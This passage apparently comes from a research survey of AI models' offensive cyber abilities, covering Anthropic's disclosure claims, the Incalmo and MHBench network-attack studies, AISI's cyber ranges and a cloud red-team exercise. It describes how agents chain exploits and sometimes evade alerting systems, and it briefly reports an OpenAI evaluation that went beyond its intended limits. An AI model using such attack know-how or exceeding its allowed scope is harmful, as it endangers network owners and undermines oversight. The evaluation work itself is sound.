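Critics quickly objected to how Anthropic presented its results. flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?*, a post on a security blog, complains that the company withheld the model, judged its own evidence, controlled what it disclosed and funded the partners who vouched for it. The post contrasts Anthropic with the security company AISLE, which published both its methods and its results when it found 12 previously unknown flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL.

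Much of this criticism is fair, and most of it also applies to OpenAI's expert-led tests. The charge of refusing to quantify is only partly right, because Carlini and colleagues give some counts and report failures that a pure advertisement would have left out. They do not give the number of attempts, however. Their selection could make the model's abilities look stronger or weaker than they are, since they publish successes but say that the exploits they can discuss are the simplest ones. Both companies also have mixed incentives. A frightening result attracts attention, but OpenAI's rating of Astra also obliged it to delay parts of the model's development and restrict access to its most advanced abilities.

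The choice of targets also biases these reports. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a language model does best on software like that in its training data, such as the Linux kernel and the major browsers. It is probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, at least when the person using it doesn't know the field. Almost all the reported chains target the first kind of software, so the reports may overstate how well a model copes with unfamiliar code. Because these products also have the strongest defences, the reports may understate what a model could do to familiar code with few protections.

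Anthropic published 15 hashes (cryptographic fingerprints of files) with the 7 April post so that outsiders could check its claims later. Carlini and colleagues admit that the hashes prove very little until the files become public, since a file could be empty. The post reports nearly a dozen Linux chains, but only four of the hashes relate to them. Two are of reports and two are of exploits, so they presumably describe two attacks. Only two more are for browser exploits.

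Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainers. For flaws reported by the day of the post, that period ended by 20 August 2026. In mid-July, before that date, the post showed all 15 hashes without their documents.

The public record has grown a great deal since. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard covered 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws. Outside security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the Claude models' findings and confirmed 94% as real. This resolves much of the doubt about whether the models find real flaws, although the firms checked individual bugs rather than chains.

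When the disclosure period for a flaw ends, the dashboard shows the project and a short title. Several entries resemble items in the April post, including a flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in the memory-safe language Rust. Another lets an attacker get past certificate checks in the cryptography library Botan, and two Linux flaws each let an ordinary account take full control. The match is an inference, because the dashboard uses a longer type of hash that can't be compared directly with those in the April post.

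One entry, a privilege escalation in FreeBSD, does seem to record a chain. Its title names two separate flaws, and it has two CVE identifiers (the industry's catalogue numbers for individual flaws). It may well be the second FreeBSD exploit for which Anthropic published hashes in April. The two Linux entries name only one flaw each, so they confirm that Claude found serious kernel flaws but not that it combined several. The dashboard has no CVE records for Chrome, Firefox or Safari themselves, so the browser chains are the part of Anthropic's April report with the least public evidence.

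## Giving models high-level commands instead of a shell

Most of the chains that Anthropic and OpenAI reported ran on a single machine. In an attack on a company's network, an agent must also move between machines. It can fail by planning badly, such as spending its time on a machine that doesn't help it get further, or by carrying out a sensible step badly, such as running a scan with the wrong settings. If models mostly fail at carrying out steps, better tools could make an existing model much more dangerous.

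Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) examined both kinds of failure in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built MHBench, a set of simulated networks, and Incalmo, an abstraction layer. This software lets a model choose high-level actions and carries out the low-level details for it. They then compared models with and without Incalmo.

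### Ten networks with planted flaws

The first version of MHBench had ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. One copies the network of the credit agency Equifax, as described in a public report on its 2017 data breach, and the attacker has to steal data from 48 databases. Another is based on the attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and the attacker has to reach 15 devices that control physical equipment. Two more resemble ordinary office networks. The other six are more artificial. In the "chain" networks, for example, each machine holds a password for another machine.

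Singer and colleagues describe each attack as a series of states, such as having access to a particular web server. The networks have between 125 and 246 states, while the tasks in an earlier test of PentestGPT, an AI hacking assistant, had fewer than ten. All the planted flaws were publicly known, none of the machines ran Windows, and nobody defended the networks.

For the baseline, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro an ordinary command line on Kali Linux, which comes with standard security tools. Each model attempted each network five times. The researchers also tried PentestGPT with GPT-4o. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, 2026) describes how PentestGPT splits the work among three model sessions, where one keeps the plan, one writes the commands and one interprets the output. A person types in the commands but makes no decisions.

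No model completed an attack on any network. Sonnet 3.7 stole 11 of the 25 files in one of the chain networks, and no other model or system achieved any goal. In its June 2025 summary of the project, Anthropic reported that the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 had taken one file from the same network, so models were already improving a little without a layer of high-level commands.

### What went wrong at the command line

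To find out why the models failed, Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each network and compared it with the models' logs. At best, the models reached 1% to 30% of the states, depending on the network. For two networks, the researchers also classified the individual commands. Between 47% and 90% were irrelevant, meaning that neither the tool nor the machine appeared in the reference solution. For example, the models guessed passwords or attacked services that had no flaw. Of the remaining commands, 6% to 41% were wrongly formed.

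A single wrong command could ruin a run. In some runs, a model scanned a machine with the wrong settings and missed the flaw that would have let it in. Nothing showed that the scan had failed, so the model never corrected it. It gave up on that machine and tried other approaches.

These categories do not separate planning errors from execution errors very well. If a bad scan makes a model miss the way in, the rest of its commands count as irrelevant, so one execution error can look like dozens of planning errors. The reference solutions are also minimal. The researchers checked by hand that they had not overlooked other routes, but a human tester exploring an unfamiliar network would also run many commands that turn out to be useless. The percentages are better evidence of what the models spent their effort on than of why they failed.

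### What the layer took over

With Incalmo, the model chooses among five actions: scan a network, move to another machine, raise its privileges on a machine, search a machine for information, and copy data out. It names the action and the machines involved, and the researchers' ordinary programs carry out the action. If the model asks to move to a machine, for example, a program checks which known flaws that machine has, looks for a matching exploit in a small library and runs it.

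The model can consult two further services at any time. One records every machine, service and password the model has discovered. The other uses this record to work out which routes to a given machine are open.

The model still decides which machine to attack next, what order to do things in and when to stop. In one 54-minute run on the Equifax network, Sonnet 3.5 took over a web server, found 48 sets of login details there and used them to empty the databases. It also took some pointless steps, such as trying to gain full control of its own machine when it already had full control.

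With the layer, the model also makes far fewer decisions during the attack. The model writes its requests as small programs, so it can order the same action against all 48 databases at once. Singer and colleagues count 246 tasks in the Equifax attack. An agent that got each task right 99% of the time, with no retries, would steal all the data in about 8% of attempts. If the layer reduced the attack to 20 decisions, an agent that got each decision right 99% of the time would succeed in about 82% of attempts.

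### Nine networks out of ten

With Incalmo, models achieved at least one goal in nine of the ten networks and every goal in five. Four of the six models that tried the Equifax network took all the data. Without Incalmo, the same four had reached less than 1% of that network's states. The most expensive attempts cost around $15.

"Nine out of ten" is a generous count, because it includes any network where at least one model achieved one goal in any of its five attempts. Singer and colleagues reasonably chose this measure because a real attacker can also keep trying, but it is a poor measure of reliability. Claude Haiku 3.5 on the Colonial Pipeline network was the only pairing of model and network that succeeded completely in all five attempts.

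In November 2025 the researchers published a revised version with 40 networks. A program generated 30 of them by creating two to four subnetworks, placing goals on 30% of the inner machines and randomly assigning flaws or exposed passwords to the steps of each route. Models with Incalmo obtained at least some of the critical assets in 37 of the 40 networks, while existing systems did so in three. The models with Incalmo obtained all the assets in only nine networks, less than a quarter, compared with half in the earlier version.

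Most of the remaining failures were in planning. In the first version, models often achieved one goal and then stopped, although they could have used the layer to find further routes. One of the office networks required a scan from outside and another from inside. No model ran the second scan successfully, and all of them went after other targets. In the best attempt on that network, the model still reached 48% of the states but stole no data.

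### Removing one part at a time

Singer and colleagues then took the layer apart, using the first ten networks for most of these tests.

| Set-up | What the model chose | What carried it out | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command line | Every command | The model's own commands | Some goals in one network of ten |
| Full layer | High-level actions | The researchers' programs | Some goals in nine of ten, all goals in five |
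| Layer without the model's access to the records and route finder | High-level actions | The researchers' programs | Success in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model |
| Records and route finder without high-level actions | 19 low-level actions | Predefined commands | No goals in any of the ten |
| Full layer with other copies of the model doing the work | High-level actions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | No goals in any of three |

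The last row is the most direct evidence that execution mattered. The planning model had the same five actions, but copies of Sonnet 3.5 had to carry them out, and the attacks failed completely. When a copy handled only one of the five actions, Sonnet 3.5 could again achieve some goals, depending on the action. Using a copy only for movement between machines worked at least partly in all three networks. So the model could do several of the steps individually but not all of them in one attack. The researchers limited each copy to ten exchanges per action because these trials cost up to $30 each, and a higher limit might have helped.

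The results in the fourth row suggest the opposite. Here the models could use ready-made low-level actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular flaw, so they had few chances to write a bad command. All nine models still failed in all ten networks, and Sonnet 3.7 did worse than it had with an ordinary command line. Singer and colleagues take this as evidence that the high-level actions are essential. It also suggests that the models had trouble putting many small, correct steps in order, which is a planning problem. Incalmo seems to have helped because it took over most of the execution and much of the detailed planning.

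Tooling mattered more than model size in this study. Small models with the high-level command layer, such as Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, together achieved every goal in five networks, while larger models without it did so in none. The small models completed as many networks as all the tested models combined. The planning left to the model was apparently simple enough that a stronger model gained little.

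### How far the result reaches

The layer contained expert knowledge about these particular networks. The researchers had written its library of nine exploits by hand, and these covered every flaw in the first ten networks. The layer cannot move to a machine whose flaw is not covered by the library. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the tooling was built with these scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. The generated networks in the November version make it less likely that the layouts happened to suit Incalmo, but they do not remove the problem of built-in expert knowledge.

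The study therefore shows what a model can do once somebody else has solved the technical part of an attack. This matters because one skilled group could build such a toolkit and share it with many others. But the study does not show that the models were already able to attack networks and were held back only by having to use a command line. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues more generally that better planning structures improve an agent but do not by themselves show that the underlying model is more capable.

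Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion in 2026, when it compared Sonnet 3.5 with and without the toolkit on the Equifax network. It said the results suggest that the model already had the strategic reasoning and lacked only technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems by itself. The company's logs give some reason to doubt this. With a plain command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the target. This serious strategic mistake is harder to make with Incalmo, because the instructions list five available actions, including "scan", that roughly outline an attack.

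### Newer models without the layer

The original study tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to the company's post, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, the model could steal all the simulated personal data from the Equifax network using only a command line and standard tools.

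The model recognised the web application, remembered the flaw behind the real breach and wrote an exploit for it without looking anything up. It relied on memory for what Incalmo had supplied from its library. The flaw is one of the best documented in the field, so this does not show that the model could do the same with an obscure one.

Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded in only two of five attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 77%. Anthropic found that the model could not make meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in this test. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, CyberScoop reported that it consistently beat its predecessor on the Carnegie Mellon networks, but that the company still saw "a critical gap" in its ability to run whole operations mostly alone. So at the end of 2025, a leading model still gained a lot from the toolkit on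 most of these networks.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) later tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on eight MHBench scenarios with a general framework for security agents and a limit of one hour. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (hidden values that mark the goals), or 41%, and completed all the small and medium-sized scenarios. With the same framework, alias2-mini, a smaller model built to run on a company's own computers, captured none. The general framework evidently did not help this weaker model as Incalmo had helped Haiku 3.5. The test did not include Incalmo, so how much Opus 4.6 would have gained from it is unknown.

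The same study added the defenders that Singer and colleagues had left out. On networks of six and 30 machines, Opus 4.6 captured every flag without defenders but none against the study's most effective arrangement of AI defenders, which secured the machines during the attack. An attacker with Incalmo might have done no better, since the layer has no built-in way to avoid detection.

*RangeFactory* (2026) provides some evidence on where newer agents get stuck. Its benchmark has 287 attack chains, each requiring the agent to take over three machines in order. Every chain appears in four networks with roughly 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible machines, so the number of irrelevant machines grows while the attack stays the same. Each of the four agents tested completed the full chain only about ten percentage points less often in the largest network than in the smallest. Yet the best model failed on nearly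 half of the networks, even with fuller information about the task. Finding the right machines was therefore a fairly small part of the difficulty, and most of it was in carrying out the attack. Each agent had one attempt per network, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns.

On some networks, the strongest models of 2026 don't need a layer of high-level commands. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack that AISI designed without one.

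### Who should do the planning

Incalmo leaves planning to the model and handles execution itself, whereas a system called CheckMate handles planning and leaves execution to the model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe CheckMate in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*. They built it after testing existing agents on 120 small targets, each with one vulnerable application. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did best when it ran on Sonnet 4.5, but it planned incoherently. It would download an exploit and then abandon it for an unrelated idea, or scan a machine thoroughly in one session and superficially in the next.

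CheckMate uses a conventional program for long-term planning. The program stores what the attacker needs before each possible action and what the action yields, and uses this to work out which actions are currently possible. The model picks one, carries it out and translates the result into a form the program can use. CheckMate raised success rates by more than 20% compared with Claude Code. On 20 tasks both could complete, it cost 53% less and took 54% less time.

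CheckMate improved results by taking over planning from the model, and Incalmo by taking over execution, so neither result alone shows whether the model's real weakness is planning or execution. Like Incalmo's, CheckMate's ready-made actions include knowledge of specialist tools that models tend to neglect, so part of its gain may come from that knowledge and not from the planner. CheckMate's targets were single applications, so the tests provide little evidence about moving between machines.

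Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, better isolated the effect of structure by keeping the model and tools the same. They had GPT-5 attempt 30 web hacking puzzles, three times each, in three designs. In the first, one agent did everything. The second added an evaluator, also a language model, that could reject a proposed action and ask for a better one. The third added a planner, which explored the target and wrote a plan for the other two to follow.

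| Design | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 19 of 30 | 12 | $0.90 | 337 seconds |
| With an evaluator | 19 of 30 | 14 | $0.64 | 799 seconds |
| With a planner and an evaluator | 19 of 30 | 16 | $0.59 | 926 seconds |

The extra roles made the agent more consistent and cheaper but slower, and they did not let it solve anything new. Changing the model had a much larger effect. The older GPT-4.1 solved only nine puzzles with the single-agent design. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 also solved 19, in one attempt at each. The most elaborate GPT-5 design averaged just under 18 per round, so a general coding agent with a strong model did at least as well as a purpose-built one. All the systems had trouble with the same kinds of flaw, including errors in a site's business rules and flaws that take precise timing to exploit.

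Consistency matters more in a long attack, so results on these short puzzles may understate how much a planner could help on a network like those in MHBench.

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), which compares several harnesses all running alias2-mini, similarly predicts that differences between harnesses will matter more as tasks get harder. It leaves open whether these differences matter less with the strongest models. Different harnesses solved different problems, and together they solved 57.6% of the problems tested. Each harness had only one attempt per problem, so some of that variety is probably luck.

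ExploitBench, a hard test, provides some evidence against the prediction. In it, giving GPT-5.5 its maker's own tools helped far less than switching to Mythos Preview. But its tasks concern a single program, and unlike Incalmo, none of its harnesses came with prewritten exploits.

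## Simulated company and industrial networks

The UK AI Security Institute also gives models a command line and standard security tools, without a layer of high-level commands. It has reported results on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks. GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged fewer than two of the 32 steps in an attack on a weakly protected network. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a much better protected network in all 12 runs. Nobody was defending either network.

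### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, the source of the 32-step attack, simulates a small company's network. AISI says it has about 20 machines on four subnets, which are sections of a network with limited connections between them. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database by a route that AISI planted. This involves surveying the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and doing some reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

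*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the harness as a standard agent loop with Kali Linux and additional security tools. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap AISI used for its earlier time horizons. That is far more than fits in a model's context window, so the harness condenses older parts of the record during the run.

AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and reports how many steps each run completed. In its study of seven models, AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 14 hours. Its reports since April 2026 give an estimate of 20 hours, which suggests that such estimates are rough.

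Cooling Tower simulates an attack of only seven steps on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Part of the range is an ordinary office network, which affected the results. In a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits SpecterOps, a US security company, with designing and building AISI's early ranges.

### What ten times as many tokens buys

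AISI's first large study of the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each generation did better than the one before at the same token budget.

Larger token budgets also helped, with each tenfold increase adding roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the average by up to 59%. An increase of that size would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to about 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for it at 100 million tokens. The study found no budget at which the gains stopped, and it notes that an attacker needs no technical skill to buy more tokens. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus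 4.6 cost about $85, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

If every tenfold increase in tokens gave Opus 4.6 about six more steps, it would need several hundred times as many tokens to complete the remaining 16, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars per run. This assumes that the model is capable of every remaining step. Mythos Preview, released about two months after Opus 4.6, finished the attack in some runs without a larger budget.

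The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert 14 hours, with about six spent on those 22 steps (roughly 16 minutes each) and about eight on the remaining ten (48 minutes each). Because the work is concentrated near the end, a model that has completed half of the steps has done well under half of the work. This is a likely reason runs stalled in the second half, since longer steps use more of the budget and give the agent more chances to go wrong.

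Weaker models stopped much earlier and for a different reason. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart of steps against tokens, in which GPT-4o's curve flattens early while those of the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. A flat curve suggests that the model has reached a step it cannot do, so more tokens only lead to more failed attempts. However, AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, so it is possible, though unlikely, that the model would have made further progress with more.

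On Cooling Tower, the most recent models in the study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. They were still the first to complete any steps there reliably.

### The first completed attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), which reports Mythos Preview's three complete runs at The Last Ones, also gives the model's results on capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden value. The model solved 73% of those at expert level. If an attack contained four independent tasks of that difficulty and everything else were easy, the model would succeed about 28% of the time. A handful of hard steps would therefore be enough to explain its completion rate on The Last Ones, without any special weakness at joining steps together.

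This early version of the model could not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so the test provided no evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment. AISI warned that the failure does not show that industrial systems are safe from such models.

AISI reported in May that the newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The earlier version had failed on that range, so this result is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the results on The Last Ones alone. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions released under the same name.

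Cooling Tower, the shorter attack, was harder for this model than The Last Ones. If steps succeed independently and at the same rate, finishing all seven steps 30% of the time implies a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 98.4% on The Last Ones. The model would then be failing about ten times as often at each step, presumably because each step in Cooling Tower takes more work. Step counts from different ranges are not comparable, and a longer attack is not necessarily harder.

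GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains extended beyond a single family of models. GPT-5.5's success is better evidence of a general trend than a second success by an Anthropic model would have been, because GPT-5.5 came from a different company with its own training methods.

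By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had come close to completing the whole simulation, according to The Decoder. Models that anyone can download were further behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI had not adapted its harness to these models, so the results may slightly understate their abilities.

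GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model were much cheaper to run than Opus 4.6, at about $46 and $1.19 for a full run. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would not help if the model kept getting stuck at the same step it could not complete, as GPT-4o seems to have done.

### A network with no planted route

AISI built its next ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range's purpose as testing whether models can find and exploit a path through a network that has no intentional one. The testers knew that a route existed in The Last Ones, but a model might have failed in Zero Energy only because there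 was no route to find. A success in Zero Energy is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three Active Directory forests, one each for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it. By default, an administrator of one forest has no rights in another, so an intruder who takes over the office network does not automatically control the research network.

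The company also had a dedicated workstation for its most powerful accounts, endpoint protection software that looked for malicious activity on each machine, and internal traffic that was signed or encrypted. SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

Each agent started on a Kali Linux machine that was connected to the network, but it had no network account. It had to recover the password hash of the built-in administrator account in the research forest. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. Many Windows services accept the hash in place of the password, so an attacker who has this one can control the research machines. AISI gave the agents only this goal.

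The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. About six weeks earlier, AISI had resumed most of the evaluations it had paused over a security incident in August.

| Model | Attacks completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

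An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would make the score 11 out of 12, which hardly changes the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Constantin reports. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the budget AISI had allowed on The Last Ones. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

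AISI says that the models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The models also built or repaired tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, the inner workings of operating systems and cryptography. An attacker can get through a weakly defended network largely by recognising known weaknesses and applying known techniques, but here the models had to develop some of the techniques themselves.

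That may also explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly mastered The Last Ones by July and then failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Its high score on the older range did not predict success on the newer one, and the newer network was not so open that any strong model could take it over.

### The router error and other gaps

The models had more access than AISI had intended. The network was supposed to expose only a few machines to the agent, so that it would have to take over one of them before it could reach the rest. A mistake in the router's configuration let the agent send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected services, including the servers that check everyone's logins, directly from its starting point.

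This removes a stage from the attack, so the successes are not evidence that the models would have got past the exposed machines. The rest of the attack was still not easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router and failed. Real companies make configuration errors too, and a model that finds and uses one is acting as a human intruder would. However, the network the models attacked was weaker than the design the NCSC reviewed.

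AISI also turned off a group of Windows features because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets out of reach even when an attacker controls the operating system. Credential Guard does not protect the central password database, so it would not have secured the final target by itself. But attackers usually advance by collecting the secrets of other accounts, and Credential Guard would have made this harder.

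The machines also lacked security updates released from September 2026 onwards, so they were at least two months out of date, and a flaw the models discovered in Zero Energy may already have had a fix. Mythos Preview has turned Windows updates into exploits within hours. A company that installs updates promptly would have been a harder target, but many companies do not.

Other features of the range may have made it harder to attack than a real company's network. It had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten servers and outdated programs that accumulate in an old network. It was also small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services to manage accounts. AISI calls such a network unusual, and the results are weak evidence about attacks that pass through a cloud provider.

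The models might have succeeded faster with better harnesses, larger budgets or help from a person, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other companies' models.

### Scenarios that branch

A planted route gives every attacker the same sequence of steps, while in a real operation each result affects which options remain. Irregular designed the ten long scenarios in CyScenarioBench around this difference. It builds each one from an attack tree, a diagram of the possible ways to reach a goal, and records what must be true before the agent can take each step. Testers can then see how an agent behaves when one branch closes or when it has to repair damage from its own mistakes.

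Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Its average success rate was 59% across all ten, or about 66% across those nine if it never solved the tenth. Both figures are well below its perfect record on Zero Energy, so that record is not a reliable guide to the model's success rate on long attacks in general. The scenarios also add results from a second tester, and both sets of results show a large gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

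Irregular argues that single-task tests underestimate operational risk because they don't show when models fail to put tasks in sequence. But such failures would normally make single-task scores overstate the risk. The scores would understate it only once models could combine tasks that seem minor on their own.

Even good scenarios are hard to place on a common scale. Irregular notes in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a complete operation may take an expert weeks or months of guided effort, and proposes a system for scoring whole scenarios. By comparison, The Last Ones represents a day or two of expert work.

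### Nobody watching

Most importantly, these ranges lack active defenders. In April AISI said its first two ranges were easier than real targets because they had no active defenders and little defensive software, and because the agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

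On a defended network, every command that might advance an attack also risks detection. If an attack took 500 commands and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an alert that somebody acted on, the agent would finish unnoticed about 61% of the time. If the chance were one in two hundred, that would fall to about 8%. Retries help an agent a lot on an undefended range, but on a defended network they add to the risk of detection. An agent that guesses passwords or scans every machine several times may succeed on The Last Ones and be locked out of a real network within minutes.

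Zero Energy partly answered this objection. It was running endpoint protection, which blocks known malicious activity, but the models succeeded anyway. It had no security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for an attentive team to notice something. Many small companies have no such team, though, so a range without defenders is fairly realistic for them.

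Irregular's smaller tests suggest that stealth has not improved along with other skills. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51% of the time on tasks that test evasion and GPT-6 Astra 52%, while the success rate on simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. If stealth is a separate ability that newer training has barely changed, results from undefended ranges will increasingly overstate what models can do against a company that monitors its network. But the difference between two models on a few tasks is weak evidence for this, and an attacker who wanted stealth could tell the agent to work slowly.

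Few tests have put an agent up against a live defender. In the test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, AI defenders shut out Opus 4.6 by changing the machines during the attack, which a real company might hesitate to do for fear of interrupting its own work. Opus 4.6 also never finished The Last Ones, so the result does not settle how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against such defenders.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, argues that testers should add active defenders instead of relying on passive targets. In its experiments, one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same system. Testers therefore have to restore a range completely between runs. Similarly, if a company cleans up incompletely after one attack, the next one could be cheaper.

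Besides noise, ranges fail to penalise other kinds of carelessness. In an industrial plant, a clumsy command can stop a pump or shut down a process. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student pilot by Ho at Stanford University, scored four models on whether they kept services running as well as on the weaknesses they found. One of its two scenarios was a simulated water-treatment plant. The study concerns the safety of authorised testing, but keeping services running also matters to intruders who don't want an outage, because stopping the plant by accident would alert the operators.

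### Starting from outside

In AISI's first two ranges, the agent started inside the network, and the router error gave the models a similar advantage in Zero Energy. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, scores 18 models on the stages of an attack on a company network, ending with control of its domain, the central system for accounts. In one version of the test, the model started outside the network with no credentials. Only Anthropic's Mythos broke in and took over the domain, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Three other models gained control of a domain in the easier version.

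Mythos scored 80 points, against 49 for xAI's Grok-4.5 in second place and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13, but its results rivalled those of Mythos after Booz Allen connected it to a harness built for attacks.

The improvement resembles Incalmo's effect on small models, and it is again unclear how much expert knowledge the harness contained. It also makes every ranking in this area harder to interpret. AISI deliberately uses a simple harness, which makes models easier to compare but may hide what a weaker model could do with better tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy occurred in AISI's set-up, and a skilled group using its own harness might have got further with the same model.

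## Attacks and tests on real networks

Testers designed every network in the previous section as a target. Company and university networks have users, old mistakes and sometimes staff who read the alerts. AI models have attacked such networks in authorised tests, during an OpenAI evaluation that went beyond its intended limits in July 2026, and on behalf of spies and criminals.

### Five steps through AISI's own cloud

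AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute had leading models attack its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The models worked on a staging copy, used for trying out changes, that held no real data but had the same defences and monitoring as the live system. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and tried to gain more privileges, read other researchers' data or steal credentials.

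One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. The attack had five independent steps and relied on a mistake in how the platform kept its users apart. It cost under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The £150 excludes the staff time spent building the automated test, and AISI doesn't report how many runs failed. The whole project used under £1,000 in tokens, which would pay for only six or seven runs at that price. AISI also doesn't name the models or score them individually. It reports that the most capable ones linked several flaws and that every model found something worth fixing, so the size of the gap between them is unclear. The flaws were mainly errors in configuration and access rights, and the exercise provides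 no evidence about memory exploits.

AISI compared three ways of using the models. Asking a coding agent to review the source code took the least preparation and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of those flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting through the reports took so much of the senior engineers' time that this method required the most labour. An autonomous agent working on the running system found the flaw in the separation of users, as did a security researcher directing a model one action at a time. Both could test ideas immediately, which is presumably why their findings were more reliable.

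The monitoring results are useful because AISI's simulated networks had nobody responding to alerts. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials. AISI doesn't report whether the alerts would have come early enough for anyone to stop the five-step attack.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

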